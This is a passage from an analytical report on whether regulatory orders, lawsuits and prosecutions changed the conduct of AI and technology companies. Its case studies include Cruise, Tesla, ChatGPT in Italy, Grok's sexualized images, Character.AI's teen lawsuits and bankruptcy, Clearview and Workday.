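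Willison (2025), in *AI Hallucination Cases*, recalls expecting that publicity about a lawyer caught with invented cases in 2023 would "inoculate" others against the mistake, but it clearly did not. OSHA's press releases did improve safety at neighboring workplaces, but managers there could decide to fix a machine. A lawyer who files an invented case usually believes it is real, and so has not weighed the penalty against the time saved. Becker's condition describes people who know they are breaking a rule. For others, a penalty works only if it persuades them to check work they have no particular reason to doubt.

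Training doesn't guarantee compliance either. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who led the AI subcommittee at a firm that had written an AI policy and trained more than 200 people. His brief contained made-up quotations. When he learned this, he deleted the quotation marks but did not correct what the brief got wrong about the cases. The court made him pay $2,500 himself and did not sanction the firm.

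Those cases were real, which made the false descriptions harder to notice. A lawyer who learns only to confirm that a case exists may stop appearing on a list made up mostly of invented citations and still mislead the court. A falling count in later years could therefore mean either that lawyers read the cases they cite or that their errors have become harder to find.

Many people on the list are litigants who represent themselves, so they have no license to lose and may never appear in court again. The list records who made each error, so researchers could compare lawyers with self-represented litigants over time. If cases involving lawyers grew more slowly while both groups took up AI at a similar pace, that would be some evidence that professional sanctions deter.

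## Case histories: permits suspended and services stopped

The Cornell count measured how many employers had posted an audit, but not why they did so. Case histories can give better evidence of the cause. The change has to follow the authority's action, and a change within days is easier to attribute to that action than one that takes a year, because less else can have happened in between. If a company changes its product only where the regulator has power, the order is probably the cause, whereas a change made everywhere suggests either that the order had influence beyond its legal reach or that something broader, such as bad publicity, was responsible. Every case also has rival explanations, so a causal claim needs evidence against the most plausible one.

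| Company | What the authority did | What the company changed | How quickly | Where | Whether it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise | California suspended its driverless permits in October 2023 | Took its driverless cars off the road | The same day in San Francisco, within days elsewhere | Across the United States | Yes, and the robotaxi business closed in December 2024 |
| Tesla | California threatened to suspend its dealer license for 30 days in December 2025 | Stopped using the name "Autopilot" | Within 63 days, after a case that took years | California | Still in place when the case ended in February 2026 |
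| OpenAI | Italy barred ChatGPT from processing Italians' data in March 2023 | Added a privacy notice, an opt-out and an age check | 29 days | Across Europe, with some changes beyond it | The regulator later alleged that one required step never happened |
| X and xAI | Several governments investigated or blocked the Grok chatbot in January 2026 | Limited image requests to paying users and added safeguards | About two weeks | On X, less so on Grok's own site | Only partly |
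| Rite Aid | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) banned its face recognition for five years in December 2023 | Nothing new, since it had stopped in 2020 | Three years before the order | All its stores | Until the chain closed in 2025 |

### Cruise

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who landed in front of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi also hit the pedestrian and ended up on top of them, according to Fox Business' *California suspends Cruise's autonomous robotaxis*. It had dragged them about 20 feet while trying to pull over. On 24 October the California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on the grounds that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The department said Cruise had at first withheld part of the video of the crash. Cruise replied that it had shared the material promptly, according to *Cruise shuts down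 self driving cars due to California safety concerns*.

The permit order is the most likely reason Cruise stopped its robotaxis across the United States, although the order had no force outside California and did not cover cars with a safety driver. The crash alone doesn't explain the halt, because Cruise had the full video all along and still kept its driverless cars running for three weeks afterwards. The federal road safety agency, NHTSA, is a more likely cause than the crash, since it was also investigating and could have sought a recall in every state. But its investigation began before the suspension and had not stopped the cars either.

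The order's part in the company's end is harder to judge. Cruise's chief executive resigned in November 2023, and about a quarter of the staff lost their jobs the next month. Cruise never regained its driverless permits. Its owner, General Motors, had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise and stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing cost and competition. Before the crash, Cruise was already losing billions of dollars a year, so General Motors might have closed it anyway, though probably later.

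Cruise paid about $2.1 million in fines: $112,500 to California's utilities commission, $1.5 million to NHTSA, and $500,000 to federal prosecutors for a false crash report. All three were for what Cruise told regulators, not for how its cars drove. The total was about 0.02 percent of what General Motors had spent on Cruise, and by the time Cruise agreed to pay, its driverless cars had been off the road for months. An executive deciding how much of the video to show a regulator would have had far more reason to fear the suspension than the fines.

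### Tesla

The same department moved much more slowly against Tesla. It accused the company of misleading buyers with the name "Autopilot", because the software needs an alert driver at all times. Fox Business' *Tesla dodges California license suspension after dropping misleading 'autopilot' marketing terms* dates the accusations to November 2023, while other press reports date them to 2022. An administrative law judge, who hears disputes between agencies and the companies they regulate, held a five-day hearing in 2025. The judge sided with the department and proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licenses for 30 days.

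On 16 December 2025 the California DMV accepted the findings against Tesla but reduced the penalty. It permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave the company 60 days to comply or have its dealer license suspended for 30 days, according to the department's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*. Tesla could comply by dropping the name "Autopilot" or by confirming that its cars could drive without a human monitoring them, Insurance Journal's *California Regulator Puts Tesla Sales Suspension Order on Hold* (2025) reports. By 17 February 2026, Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in California and was calling its more advanced software Full Self-Driving "supervised", Petrow-Cohen reported in the Los Angeles Times. The department then closed the matter.

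The timing suggests that the license threat caused the change. Tesla had sold cars under the Autopilot name for about a decade and kept it through the accusations and the hearing, then dropped it within the 60 days. Another possible reason is that dropping the name suited Tesla's plans to sell Full Self-Driving. Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026) calls the change a "convenient FSD pivot". Even if the threat was decisive, Tesla had to give up only a name, which was worth far less than a month of sales in its largest American market.

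The rule covers advertising, so a new name is a real change in the conduct it regulates. The cars still drive as they did before, though, and nobody seems to have measured whether drivers now trust the software less. Tesla protested that "not one single customer came forward" with a problem. If that is true, the case supports the point from Pennsylvania's suit against Character.AI that a licensing authority can act without waiting for a victim.

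The softer penalty fits Becker's remark that most punishments other than fines also hurt third parties. Suspending the manufacturing license could have idled Tesla's California factory, and the department may not have wanted to harm the workers over a marketing claim. Cruise's cars posed a danger, which made an immediate suspension much easier to justify.

### ChatGPT in Italy

On 30 March 2023, ten days after a leak exposed some users' chats and payment details, Italy's Garante ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country almost at once. On 11 April the regulator set out its conditions for lifting the order, which Garante's *ChatGPT* (2023) lists. By the end of the month OpenAI had to:

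- publish a notice, readable before sign-up, on how it used personal data;
- ask users to declare their age;
- stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data, and rely on consent or "legitimate interest" instead;
- let people, including those who had never used ChatGPT, object to the use of their data and have false statements about them corrected or erased.

ChatGPT returned on 28 April, 29 days after the ban. The changes closely matched the regulator's demands, so general public criticism is unlikely to have caused them. Several other European regulators opened inquiries that spring, but none had ordered OpenAI to do anything. Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy’s Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT* reports that the company applied the changes across Europe. ANSA's *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT* (2023) reports that some of the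 new information also went to users outside Europe. On the ladder of outcomes, the notice counts as a document and the opt-out as a changed feature. The age check was weak because it relied on the age users gave.

Some conditions were due only after the service resumed. OpenAI had to run an information campaign in the Italian media by 15 May and introduce a proper age verification system by 30 September. In November 2024 the Garante fined it €15 million, partly on the ground that it had never run the campaign. OpenAI contested this, and no court has ruled on it. If the regulator was right, OpenAI met the conditions for resuming service in Italy but neglected one that was due later, when the regulator could threaten little more than a fine.

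In March 2025 a judge suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI guarantee the full amount, and a year later the court in Rome annulled it without considering whether OpenAI had broken the law (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). Ireland's regulator had recognized OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its European base in February 2024, while the Italian case was still open, so under the GDPR the file should have gone to Ireland. According to ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026), the Irish regulator can still take up the allegations.

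Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) partly credits the 2023 investigations for OpenAI's decision to set up in Europe at all, but the dates don't fully support this. In the court record, OpenAI says it created its European subsidiary on 24 March 2023, six days before the Italian ban. The ban may have sped up what followed, but it can't have prompted OpenAI to create the subsidiary.

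Shutting off a popular service could hurt the people who rely on it. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) tested for such harm from Italy's ChatGPT ban by comparing Italian software developers with Austrian, French and Spanish ones, more than 36,000 in all, during the four working days before and after the ban. Experienced Italian developers got slightly less routine work done. Inexperienced ones became about 10% more likely to record any output in the first two days, perhaps because they no longer had to correct ChatGPT's mistakes. The small disruption weakens one argument for regulators to hold back, although other AI tools remained available and the study covered only four working days of the ban.

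### Grok's sexualized images

In late December 2025, users of the social network X found that its built-in chatbot, Grok, would edit photographs to undress the people in them on request. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, owns both X and Grok. Researchers outside the company counted the images, so there are figures from both before and after X acted, which is unusual.

AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), from a European research group, reports that 53% of 20,000 Grok images posted between 25 December and 1 January showed people in minimal clothing. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, classed 65% of a different sample of 20,000 as sexualized, including 101 images that appeared to show children. The Decoder reports that the group extrapolated to all 4.6 million images Grok made in the period and estimated about 3 million sexualized images, including some 23,000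 of children. Because the sample had only 101 such cases, sampling error alone puts the number of children's images anywhere from roughly 19,000 to 28,000. The New York Times counted at least 1.8 million sexualized images of women over nine days.

Governments reacted within days:

| Date in January 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 | French authorities open an investigation |
| 5 | Ofcom, the British online safety regulator, contacts X and sets a deadline of 9 January |
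| 8 | The European Commission orders X to keep its internal records on Grok |
| 9 | X limits image generation to paying subscribers |
| 12 | Ofcom opens a formal investigation, and Malaysia and Indonesia have blocked Grok |
| 13–14 | Fewer than 10% of Grok's images on X show people in minimal clothing |
| 15 | X announces measures against intimate images of real people |

The share of images showing people in minimal clothing therefore fell by at least four-fifths in under two weeks, before any authority had imposed a fine. The paywall can't explain that fall unless paying users had been making much tamer requests than other users, but it probably reduced the total number of images. Paying users had made 22% of the images before 9 January. If they kept making as many, the smaller total and the lower share together would have cut the number of images showing people in minimal clothing by about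 96%.

It isn't possible to tell from these dates which pressure worked, because the criminal inquiry, the regulators' demands, the national blocks and the public outrage all came together. X introduced its paywall on the day of Ofcom's deadline, which was also a day after the Commission's order. AI Forensics gives the share only up to 1 January and again for 13–14 January. The other two counts run further into January, but they are totals over nine and eleven days, so they don't show when the fall began. It may have started before the blocks. X applied some of its restrictions by location, according to *Grok Still Allows Undressing of Women, Despite New Geo-based Restrictions*, by the American campaign group NCOSE. This suggests that the law mattered as well as the publicity, because bad publicity spreads everywhere and a company worried only about its reputation would have had little reason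 to vary its restrictions by location.

The change was also incomplete, as Grok could still produce sexualized images of people on 20 January. Its separate image tool, Grok Imagine, made far more explicit ones than the chatbot on X. AI Forensics points out that the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms, covered X but not Grok's own website and app, so pressure on X did not extend to the more explicit product. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, 29% of the sexualized images of children in the other group's sample were still accessible on 15 January.

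Offlimits, a Dutch center on online sexual abuse, thought regulators were moving too slowly and sued. On 26 March an Amsterdam court banned Grok from undressing people who live in the Netherlands, with a penalty of €100,000 a day for each defendant (Jahangir, 2026, *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-Generated Sexual Abuse Content*). The judge accepted that X had taken some measures but doubted that they worked. Shortly before the hearing, with those measures already in place, Offlimits had used Grok to make a video of an undressed person (The Brussels Times, 2026, *Court bans Grok from publishing deepfake nudes without consent*). Offlimits (2026) argues that the ban works worldwide because Grok doesn't check where its victims live. The penalty is capped at €10 million, so a company that disobeyed for 100 days would owe nothing more for continuing.

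The slower investigations have produced less. The Commission's investigation was still unresolved on 3 December 2026, according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026). The Digital Services Act requires X to assess the risks of its service every year. X produced all three required reports, but Vergnolle found that none had assessed Grok, the feature that caused the scandal, and that one had classed the spread of child abuse images as a "low risk item". In early December 2026 the EU began to enforce a separate ban on AI tools that undress people, but Vergnolle doubts that a new rule will help if regulators don't enforce the old one.

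### Rite Aid's face recognition

From 2012 to 2020, the American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of stores to spot suspected shoplifters. The FTC alleged that the system produced thousands of false matches, that staff followed or accused innocent customers as a result, and that the errors were more likely in Black and Asian neighborhoods. In December 2023 Rite Aid agreed to an order that banned it from using face recognition for security for five years. It also had to delete the customer images it had collected and any algorithms it had built from them.

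The FTC's order against Rite Aid, which combined a ban with deletion, is on paper one of the strongest remedies in AI law, since deletion takes away what the company gained from the violation. But Rite Aid had stopped using its face recognition system in 2020, more than three years before the order, so the ban can't be why it stopped. Publicity is a better explanation than the FTC, since Reuters published an investigation around the time of the withdrawal. Texas likewise sued Facebook over face recognition only after the company had shut the feature down. A ban this late can still keep a company from resuming the practice and warn other retailers. Rite Aid closed its last stores in 2025, less than halfway through the ban.

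### Orders that companies ignored or outlasted

The orders against Cruise and ChatGPT are well known partly because they had such visible results, so a list of memorable cases will exaggerate what stop orders achieve. Some companies hardly reacted. Clearview AI, an American company that built a face-search engine from online photographs, had no European office that regulators could inspect or service they could suspend. In October 2022 the French regulator CNIL fined it €20 million and ordered it to stop collecting photographs of people in France and to delete those it had. Clearview had two months to comply before a penalty of €100,000 a day began. It sent no proof of compliance, and in May 2023 CNIL added €5.2 million, the penalty for 52 days. In 2024 the Dutch regulator also fined Clearview and remarked that the earlier fines did not seem to have changed its conduct.

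The same Italian authority used the same kind of emergency order against OpenAI and DeepSeek. OpenAI negotiated, and ChatGPT was back within a month. DeepSeek's companies denied that European law applied to them, and the Cross-Border Data Forum described the ban as still in force in March 2026, more than a year later. The order may have reduced Italians' use of DeepSeek, but it hasn't produced a more private version. Users can also get around a block. Kreitmeir and Raschky found tentative evidence that Italians turned to virtual private networks, which hide a user's location, soon after ChatGPT became unavailable.

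A company can also comply with an order that turns out to be narrow. In August 2024 Ireland's Data Protection Commission went to court to stop X from training Grok on Europeans' public posts. X agreed to a permanent halt, but only for posts it had processed between May and August of that year. In April 2025 the regulator opened a new inquiry into the use of Europeans' posts to train Grok.

Most inquiries never lead to an order. Regulators in Italy, Spain, Poland, France and Germany opened investigations into ChatGPT in 2023. By March 2026 only Italy had issued a final decision on ChatGPT's launch period, and the court in Rome annulled that decision.

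People also forget less famous successes. In June 2024, after talks with the Irish regulator, Meta paused its plan to train AI models on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts. It went ahead in May 2025 with clearer notices, an easier way to object and filters on what the models could reveal. The Irish regulator has collected very little of the fines it has imposed, but it delayed Meta's plan by almost a year without a fine or a formal order.

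## Case histories: lawsuits and criminal cases

Meta paused its training plan because a regulator objected beforehand. Private suits and prosecutions usually start after the harm, and a company may react to the filing, a ruling that lets the case continue, a settlement or a verdict. Linking a product change to one of these events is harder than linking it to a permit suspension, because newspapers and legislators often take up the same case in the same weeks.

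### Chatbots and teenagers

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after long, intimate conversations with characters on Character.AI. In October 2024 his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google, which had close ties to it. The day she sued, the company introduced measures to keep minors out of sexual conversations, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. TechRadar's *Character.AI institutes new safety measures for AI chatbot conversations* describes another measure, a pop-up that directs users who mention suicide to a prevention hotline.

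In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in a California court over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT for months. They alleged that OpenAI's monitoring had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm but had not ended the conversations.

| Date | Pressure | Change in the product |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Garcia sues Character.AI | Character.AI adds the hotline pop-up and stricter filtering for minors |
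| December 2024 | Two Texas families sue Character.AI | Character.AI gives under-18s a separate model and announces parental controls |
| August 2025 | The Raines sue OpenAI | OpenAI says parental controls are coming |
| September 2025 | The FTC questions seven chatbot companies, parents testify in the Senate, and more families sue Character.AI | OpenAI releases parental controls |
| October 2025 | California adopts a law on companion chatbots, and senators propose banning AI companions for minors | Character.AI limits under-18s to two hours a day |
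| November 2025 | Seven more suits against OpenAI | Character.AI ends open-ended chat for under-18s |

Safety features take more than a day to build, so Garcia's suit probably affected when Character.AI announced its first measures, not whether it developed them. Futurism reported that the company had also promised a separate model for teenagers, without a firm timeline, before the Texas families sued. The company released it within days of their suit. TechRadar's *Character.AI won't let its chatbots get romantic with teenagers anymore* describes narrower guardrails meant to prevent romantic or suggestive replies. On this evidence, the suits led the company to release features it had only vaguely planned.

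The possible causes of OpenAI's parental controls are easier to narrow down. The company set a date for them a week after the Raines filed suit, before the FTC's inquiry and the Senate hearing, so neither of those can have prompted the decision. Press coverage could have, since the New York Times published the family's story on the day of the filing. The effects of the coverage and the lawsuit can't be separated, because a suit gives reporters a named victim and pages of chat logs. The controls let parents link their accounts with a teenager's, set quiet hours and receive an alert about signs of acute distress, but they don't help teenagers whose parents don't use them. OpenAI launched the next version in August 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT for Teens* that it applies automatically to every user whom OpenAI detects as under 18, and that it rules out romantic language and implied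 feelings.

Character.AI's ban is the largest change in the table and the hardest to attribute to one suit. On 29 October 2025, the company announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November (Fortune, 2025). That was a year after Garcia sued and five months after the judge in that case let most of the claims proceed. The announcement also came a day after the Senate bill, but a company can't plan a withdrawal like this overnight. In the announcement, as quoted by The Record, the company referred to regulators' questions about the content teenagers may encounter. A company defending several suits has an obvious reason not to say that they made it change.

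US federal rules of evidence generally stop plaintiffs from using a later safety improvement to prove that the earlier product was defective or that its maker was negligent. Without this rule, a company's lawyers might advise it to leave a dangerous feature unchanged until the case ended.

No law then in force required Character.AI to go as far as it did, but Becker's condition suggests why it might have done so. Minors held about a tenth of the accounts that state attorneys general later counted but were the subject of nearly all the damaging lawsuits, so giving up those accounts would remove most of the future legal risk. OpenAI faced similar claims but kept teenagers on ChatGPT, where they are worth more to the company as students and future customers.

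The ban also applied outside the jurisdictions of the courts hearing the cases. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, lists the same cutoff date in its guide to the app. The ban's effect depends on whether the company can tell who is under 18. *After teen death lawsuits, Character.AI will restrict chats for under-18 users* describes a system that infers age from conversations and linked social media accounts. Meetali Jain, whose Tech Justice Law Project represents families in these suits, called the ban a "good first step" but said the plan lacked detail, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues*. On the ladder of outcomes, Character.AI withdrew its main product from one group of users. It is unknown whether fewer teenagers came to harm, since they could move to another companion app.

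### What Character.AI's bankruptcy means for claimants

Character.AI and Google agreed to settle the families' lawsuits in January 2026, and the court dismissed Garcia's case that October, according to Jones (2026, *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*). Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds" (CBS News, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*).

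The accounts suggest that operational problems contributed most to Character.AI's bankruptcy. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) relays figures that the news site 404 Media found in the chief executive's court declaration. The company spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025, while its total revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month. In August 2026 it was still losing $8 million to $9 million a month. It would have needed new investors even if nobody had sued. The lawsuits may have helped scare investors off, since 404 Media's reporter noted that larger AI companies with similar costs have kept raising money, but nobody can measure that effect from the filings.

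Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* puts Character.AI's debts at more than $50 million. Two bidders won the bankruptcy auction. Disney offered $20 million, mainly for a license to some of the technology. A new company, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, bid over $32 million in cash and other consideration for the app, the brand and the AI models, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction (2026)*. Only $24.7 million of that is cash (The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026)). The two bids therefore total about $44.7 million in cash, less than the company owes.

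The sale still needs the court's approval, and a hearing is set for 7 and 8 December 2026. If the judge approves it, anyone harmed by a character before the sale will have great difficulty suing the new owner. The company is selling its assets "free and clear" of claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice (2026)*. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the contract the buyer signed in November also requires a court order that the buyer has no liability for earlier "user interactions". Claimants who have not settled would instead have to seek a share of the sale money, after the bankruptcy's lawyers and bankers and any lenders with security over the assets have been paid.

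Plaintiffs may still be able to collect from other defendants. Google was a defendant in Garcia's suit and joined the settlement, much as DuPont faced suits after the maker of the failed jaw implants went bankrupt. In 2024, two months before Garcia sued, Google paid $2.7 billion in a deal with Character.AI. Much of that money went to Character.AI's shareholders, and its founders returned to Google. By the time of the first suit, the people who had built and financed the product had taken most of their profit, and the remaining company was nearly judgment-proof.

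State authorities have slightly more room than private plaintiffs. Bankruptcy automatically halts private suits against the company, but a state can usually continue a case that seeks an order to protect the public, although it can't collect a fine outside the bankruptcy. The states have also tried to influence the sale. The judge indicated at a hearing that 40 states' objections to the bidding rules would fail (Rijo (2026), in *Judge to overrule 40 states' objections to Character.ai's Disney sale rules*). On 20 November a coalition of states asked the judge to keep sensitive data, and models trained on it, out of the sale. Twelve days later the company announced that the buyer would not receive the accounts or data of users under 18. The states' request may have led to that term, though a buyer would have its own reasons to avoid children's chat logs.

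Leaving out the accounts doesn't remove what the models learned from them. Jones cites the company's disclosure that it trains on users' conversations, and earlier FTC orders that made companies destroy models built on improperly obtained data. The future of the teen ban is also uncertain. The company says the buyer is committed to its safety standards, but Rijo found nothing in the November contract that commits the buyer to them after the sale. When a company makes a change to avoid lawsuits, a buyer that the sale shields from those lawsuits may not keep it.

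### Clearview AI

Clearview, the face-search company that ignored a French order and fine, faced private suits in the United States during the same years, which allows a comparison of enforcement mechanisms within one firm.

| Action against Clearview | Sanction or demand | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Suits under Illinois's biometric law, from January 2020 | Damages and a court order | In May 2020 it told the court it was dropping private customers and all Illinois accounts |
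| Suit by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), settled in May 2022 | No database access for most private buyers nationwide, and none for Illinois bodies for five years | Made most of the 2020 change binding |
| Nationwide class action, settlement approved in March 2025 | A 23% stake in the company, valued at about $52 million | No cash at the outset |
| Fines from Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands, 2022–2024 | About €96 million in total, with orders to delete data | Ignored, according to noyb |
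| British fine, 2022 | £7.5 million | Contested on the ground that British law did not apply |
| Criminal complaint by noyb in Austria, October 2025 | Up to a year in prison for those responsible | A request to prosecutors, not a charge |

The Illinois suits most likely caused the change in Clearview's sales. The New York Times had exposed the company in January 2020, but that bad publicity was national. Clearview cut off police forces in Illinois while it kept serving police elsewhere, which makes sense only as a response to Illinois law. It also announced the change in a filing that asked a judge not to impose an injunction. The 2022 settlement had little effect on its daily business, and Clearview's lawyer said at the time that it required no material change. But the settlement made the company's promise to stop selling to private buyers binding.

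Clearview could not afford the damages it might have owed in the class action, so the settlement gave the people whose faces it had collected a share of the company's future value. They will be paid more if Clearview prospers by selling searches of their faces. Attorneys general from 22 states objected to the settlement, partly because it did not restrict what the company does.

The European fines against Clearview were larger than the class settlement but had less effect, because regulators there had nothing to seize or suspend. A US court could have ordered the company to stop or seized its assets. Austrian prosecutors could at least make it risky for Clearview's managers to travel to Europe, which fines can't do, so noyb turned to criminal law after the fines failed.

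### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at employers that used Workday's hiring software and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied, a sign of automated screening that most applicants never get. In February 2023, Mobley sued Workday rather than the employers.

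In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin held that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers using its software, because they had allegedly handed it part of their hiring decisions. In May 2025 she let the age discrimination claim proceed on behalf of applicants over 40 across the country. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates, and Workday denies that it does. The claim could cover a very large number of people, since Workday told the court that its software had been used to reject 1.1 billion applications in the period concerned.

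The rulings did not order Workday to change its software, and there is no public evidence that the suit led it to change how the software ranks people. Its visible response was to announce in 2025 that outside assessors had checked its AI governance against two published standards, but a supplier might also do this to reassure customers who did not know about Mobley. Outsiders could not see a change to the scoring, so the lack of evidence is a weaker sign that nothing changed than it would be for a chatbot.

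One plaintiff with a credible claim has still won an order for a partial list of companies that use AI hiring tools, while the agency that enforces New York City's hiring law has no such list. In July 2025 Judge Lin ordered Workday to list the customers that had switched on the features of HiredScore, an AI recruiting company that Workday had bought.

### The conviction of Uber's security chief

In November 2016, hackers told Uber they had stolen data on 57 million riders and drivers. Joe Sullivan, the chief security officer, had testified to the FTC about an earlier breach ten days before, but he did not tell the agency about the new one. Uber paid the hackers $100,000 through a program meant for researchers who report security flaws, and had them sign agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data.

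A jury convicted Sullivan in October 2022 of obstructing the FTC and concealing a felony. Prosecutors asked for 15 months in prison, but the judge imposed three years' probation and a $50,000 fine. An appeals court upheld the conviction in March 2025, more than eight years after the breach. Uber avoided prosecution by admitting what its staff had done and cooperating.

The conviction can't explain Uber's change of conduct, because a new chief executive disclosed the breach and fired Sullivan in November 2017, almost three years before prosecutors filed charges. Any effect must therefore be on other companies, and the evidence for that is thin. Breach reporting may well have improved since 2022, but in December 2023 the US securities regulator began requiring listed companies to disclose a serious cyberattack within four business days of judging it to be serious. No one seems to have separated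 the effects of that rule and the verdict. The same regulator sued the software company SolarWinds and its security chief in 2023, lost most of the case the next year and dropped the rest in 2025, which can only have weakened any deterrent effect of the conviction.

Sullivan's crime was hiding the breach, not failing to prevent it. The case fits Kaplow and Shavell's argument that reporting a violation should carry a lower expected penalty than concealing it, and is a useful model for laws that require AI companies to report safety incidents. But companies can respond by buying their security chiefs better insurance and legal protection, which protects the executives without making the companies any quicker to report.

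### Prosecutions of AI founders

Prosecutors who charged AI founders in 2025 mostly accused them of lying to investors. In April 2025, federal prosecutors in New York charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, with fraud. Saniger had raised more than $40 million by saying that AI completed customers' purchases. According to the indictment, the app's automation rate was effectively zero, and workers in a Philippine call center completed the purchases by hand. That January, prosecutors in San Francisco had charged Alexander Beckman, the founder of the chatbot company GameOn, accusing him of inventing revenue and bank records.

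These charges came too late to change the companies. Nate had run out of money and sold its assets more than two years earlier. The charges may make other founders more careful about what they tell investors, but they give a company no reason to test a model more thoroughly before release, because a founder who honestly described a dangerous product would not face them.

Fraud is a natural choice for prosecutors because investors keep the slides they were shown, know how much they lost and can afford lawyers to press a complaint. Prosecutors then only have to compare the promise with the company's records. Prosecuting a company over what its chatbot told a teenager would require a criminal law that covers the conduct and proof of what someone at the company knew. The Park doctrine removes the need to prove knowledge, but it applies to food and drug law. The French criminal inquiry into Grok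 is an attempt at the harder kind of case, where the victims are the people in the images rather than the company's investors.

### What blunts a lawsuit and what sharpens it

The terms of Character.AI's settlement with the families are secret, so a rival can't tell whether a similar death would cost it $1 million or $100 million. In Becker's terms, the rival learns that the probability of a suit has risen but not the size of the sanction. Class settlements give companies more information because a judge has to approve them in public, which is why the amount of Facebook's $650 million settlement is known. Settling also prevents a jury from deciding whether the product was defective. The most useful legal result of Garcia's case for other families is an early ruling from May 2025. The judge treated the app as a product for the purpose of liability claims and declined, at that stage, to treat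 the chatbot's output as protected speech.

Delay weakens the signal from a lawsuit when products change quickly. During the two years of Garcia's case, Character.AI moved from developing its own models to adapting open-weight ones, which anyone can download and modify. A verdict would therefore have concerned a system that the company no longer ran.

Insurance moves part of the cost to an insurer that did not make the decision, and with a new technology insurers can hardly tell careful companies from careless ones. In late 2025 several large US insurers, including W. R. Berkley and Great American, sought regulators' permission to exclude AI-related claims from business policies. An exclusion makes a wealthy company more careful because it has to pay its own damages, but with a start-up it may only mean that the victims collect nothing.

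Once a US civil case survives the first attempts to dismiss it, discovery lets each side demand the other's internal documents and question its staff under oath. This helps address a problem Shavell identified, that the company often knows more about the risk than anyone who might sue or regulate it. In litigation by school districts against social media companies, a court filing unsealed in November 2025 described internal Meta research in which people who left Facebook for a week reported less depression and anxiety. The plaintiffs alleged that Meta had shelved the project. Other plaintiffs, legislators and regulators could read the filing whether or not the school districts won.

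Internal documents can also increase what a company pays in a lawsuit. The Raines amended their complaint in October 2025 to allege that OpenAI had deliberately relaxed its rules on conversations about self-harm before their son's death. OpenAI denies responsibility and says ChatGPT urged Adam Raine more than 100 times to seek help. If internal messages showed that managers knew of the danger and went ahead, a jury could add punitive damages, which California does not let companies insure against. A company that fears such messages has good reason to settle before it must hand them over, so the threat of discovery often leads to a settlement that keeps the documents private.

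Discovery also burdens plaintiffs. OpenAI's lawyers asked the Raines for a list of those who attended their son's memorial, and a family that expects such requests may decide not to sue. Fear of disclosure can also discourage research inside companies. An employer that hides an unfavorable bias audit from applicants' lawyers has still done the audit, but a developer that expects its safety studies to be quoted in court may stop commissioning them. It would then know less about its product than it is legally presumed to know.

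## Surveys and interviews: what company staff say moves them

Character.AI didn't cite the lawsuits against it as a reason when it ended open-ended chat for teenagers. Surveys and interviews let researchers question the people who make such decisions, often anonymously. These methods can also reveal decisions that leave no public trace, such as a plan that a company dropped after its lawyer objected. But staff may flatter their employer, argue for weaker rules or misremember.

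### Prison and disqualification ahead of fines

British competition law is useful here because a single price-fixing agreement can have five consequences. The company can have to pay a fine of up to 10% of annual turnover, owe damages to its customers and suffer bad publicity. Its managers can go to prison for up to five years, and a court can disqualify a director from running any company for up to 15 years. Disqualification is much like losing a professional license, although directors don't need a license.

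The Office of Fair Trading (OFT), then Britain's competition authority, paid for two studies of which consequences companies fear. Deloitte, a consultancy, carried out the first in early 2007, surveying 202 companies and 234 senior competition lawyers by telephone. The second, London Economics' *The impact of competition interventions on compliance and deterrence* (2011), covered 809 companies and 27 legal professionals. *Disqualification Orders for Directors Involved in Cartels* (Stephan, 2011) gives the full ranking of consequences by the companies in the 2007 survey.

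| Who answered | What drives compliance, strongest first |
|---|---|
| Companies, 2007 | Criminal penalties, director disqualification, bad publicity, fines, private damages |
| Lawyers, 2007 | Fines in second place, ahead of disqualification |
| Companies, 2011 | Reputational damage and criminal penalties, with fines close behind |
| Lawyers, 2011 | Fines, criminal penalties, leniency for companies that confess |

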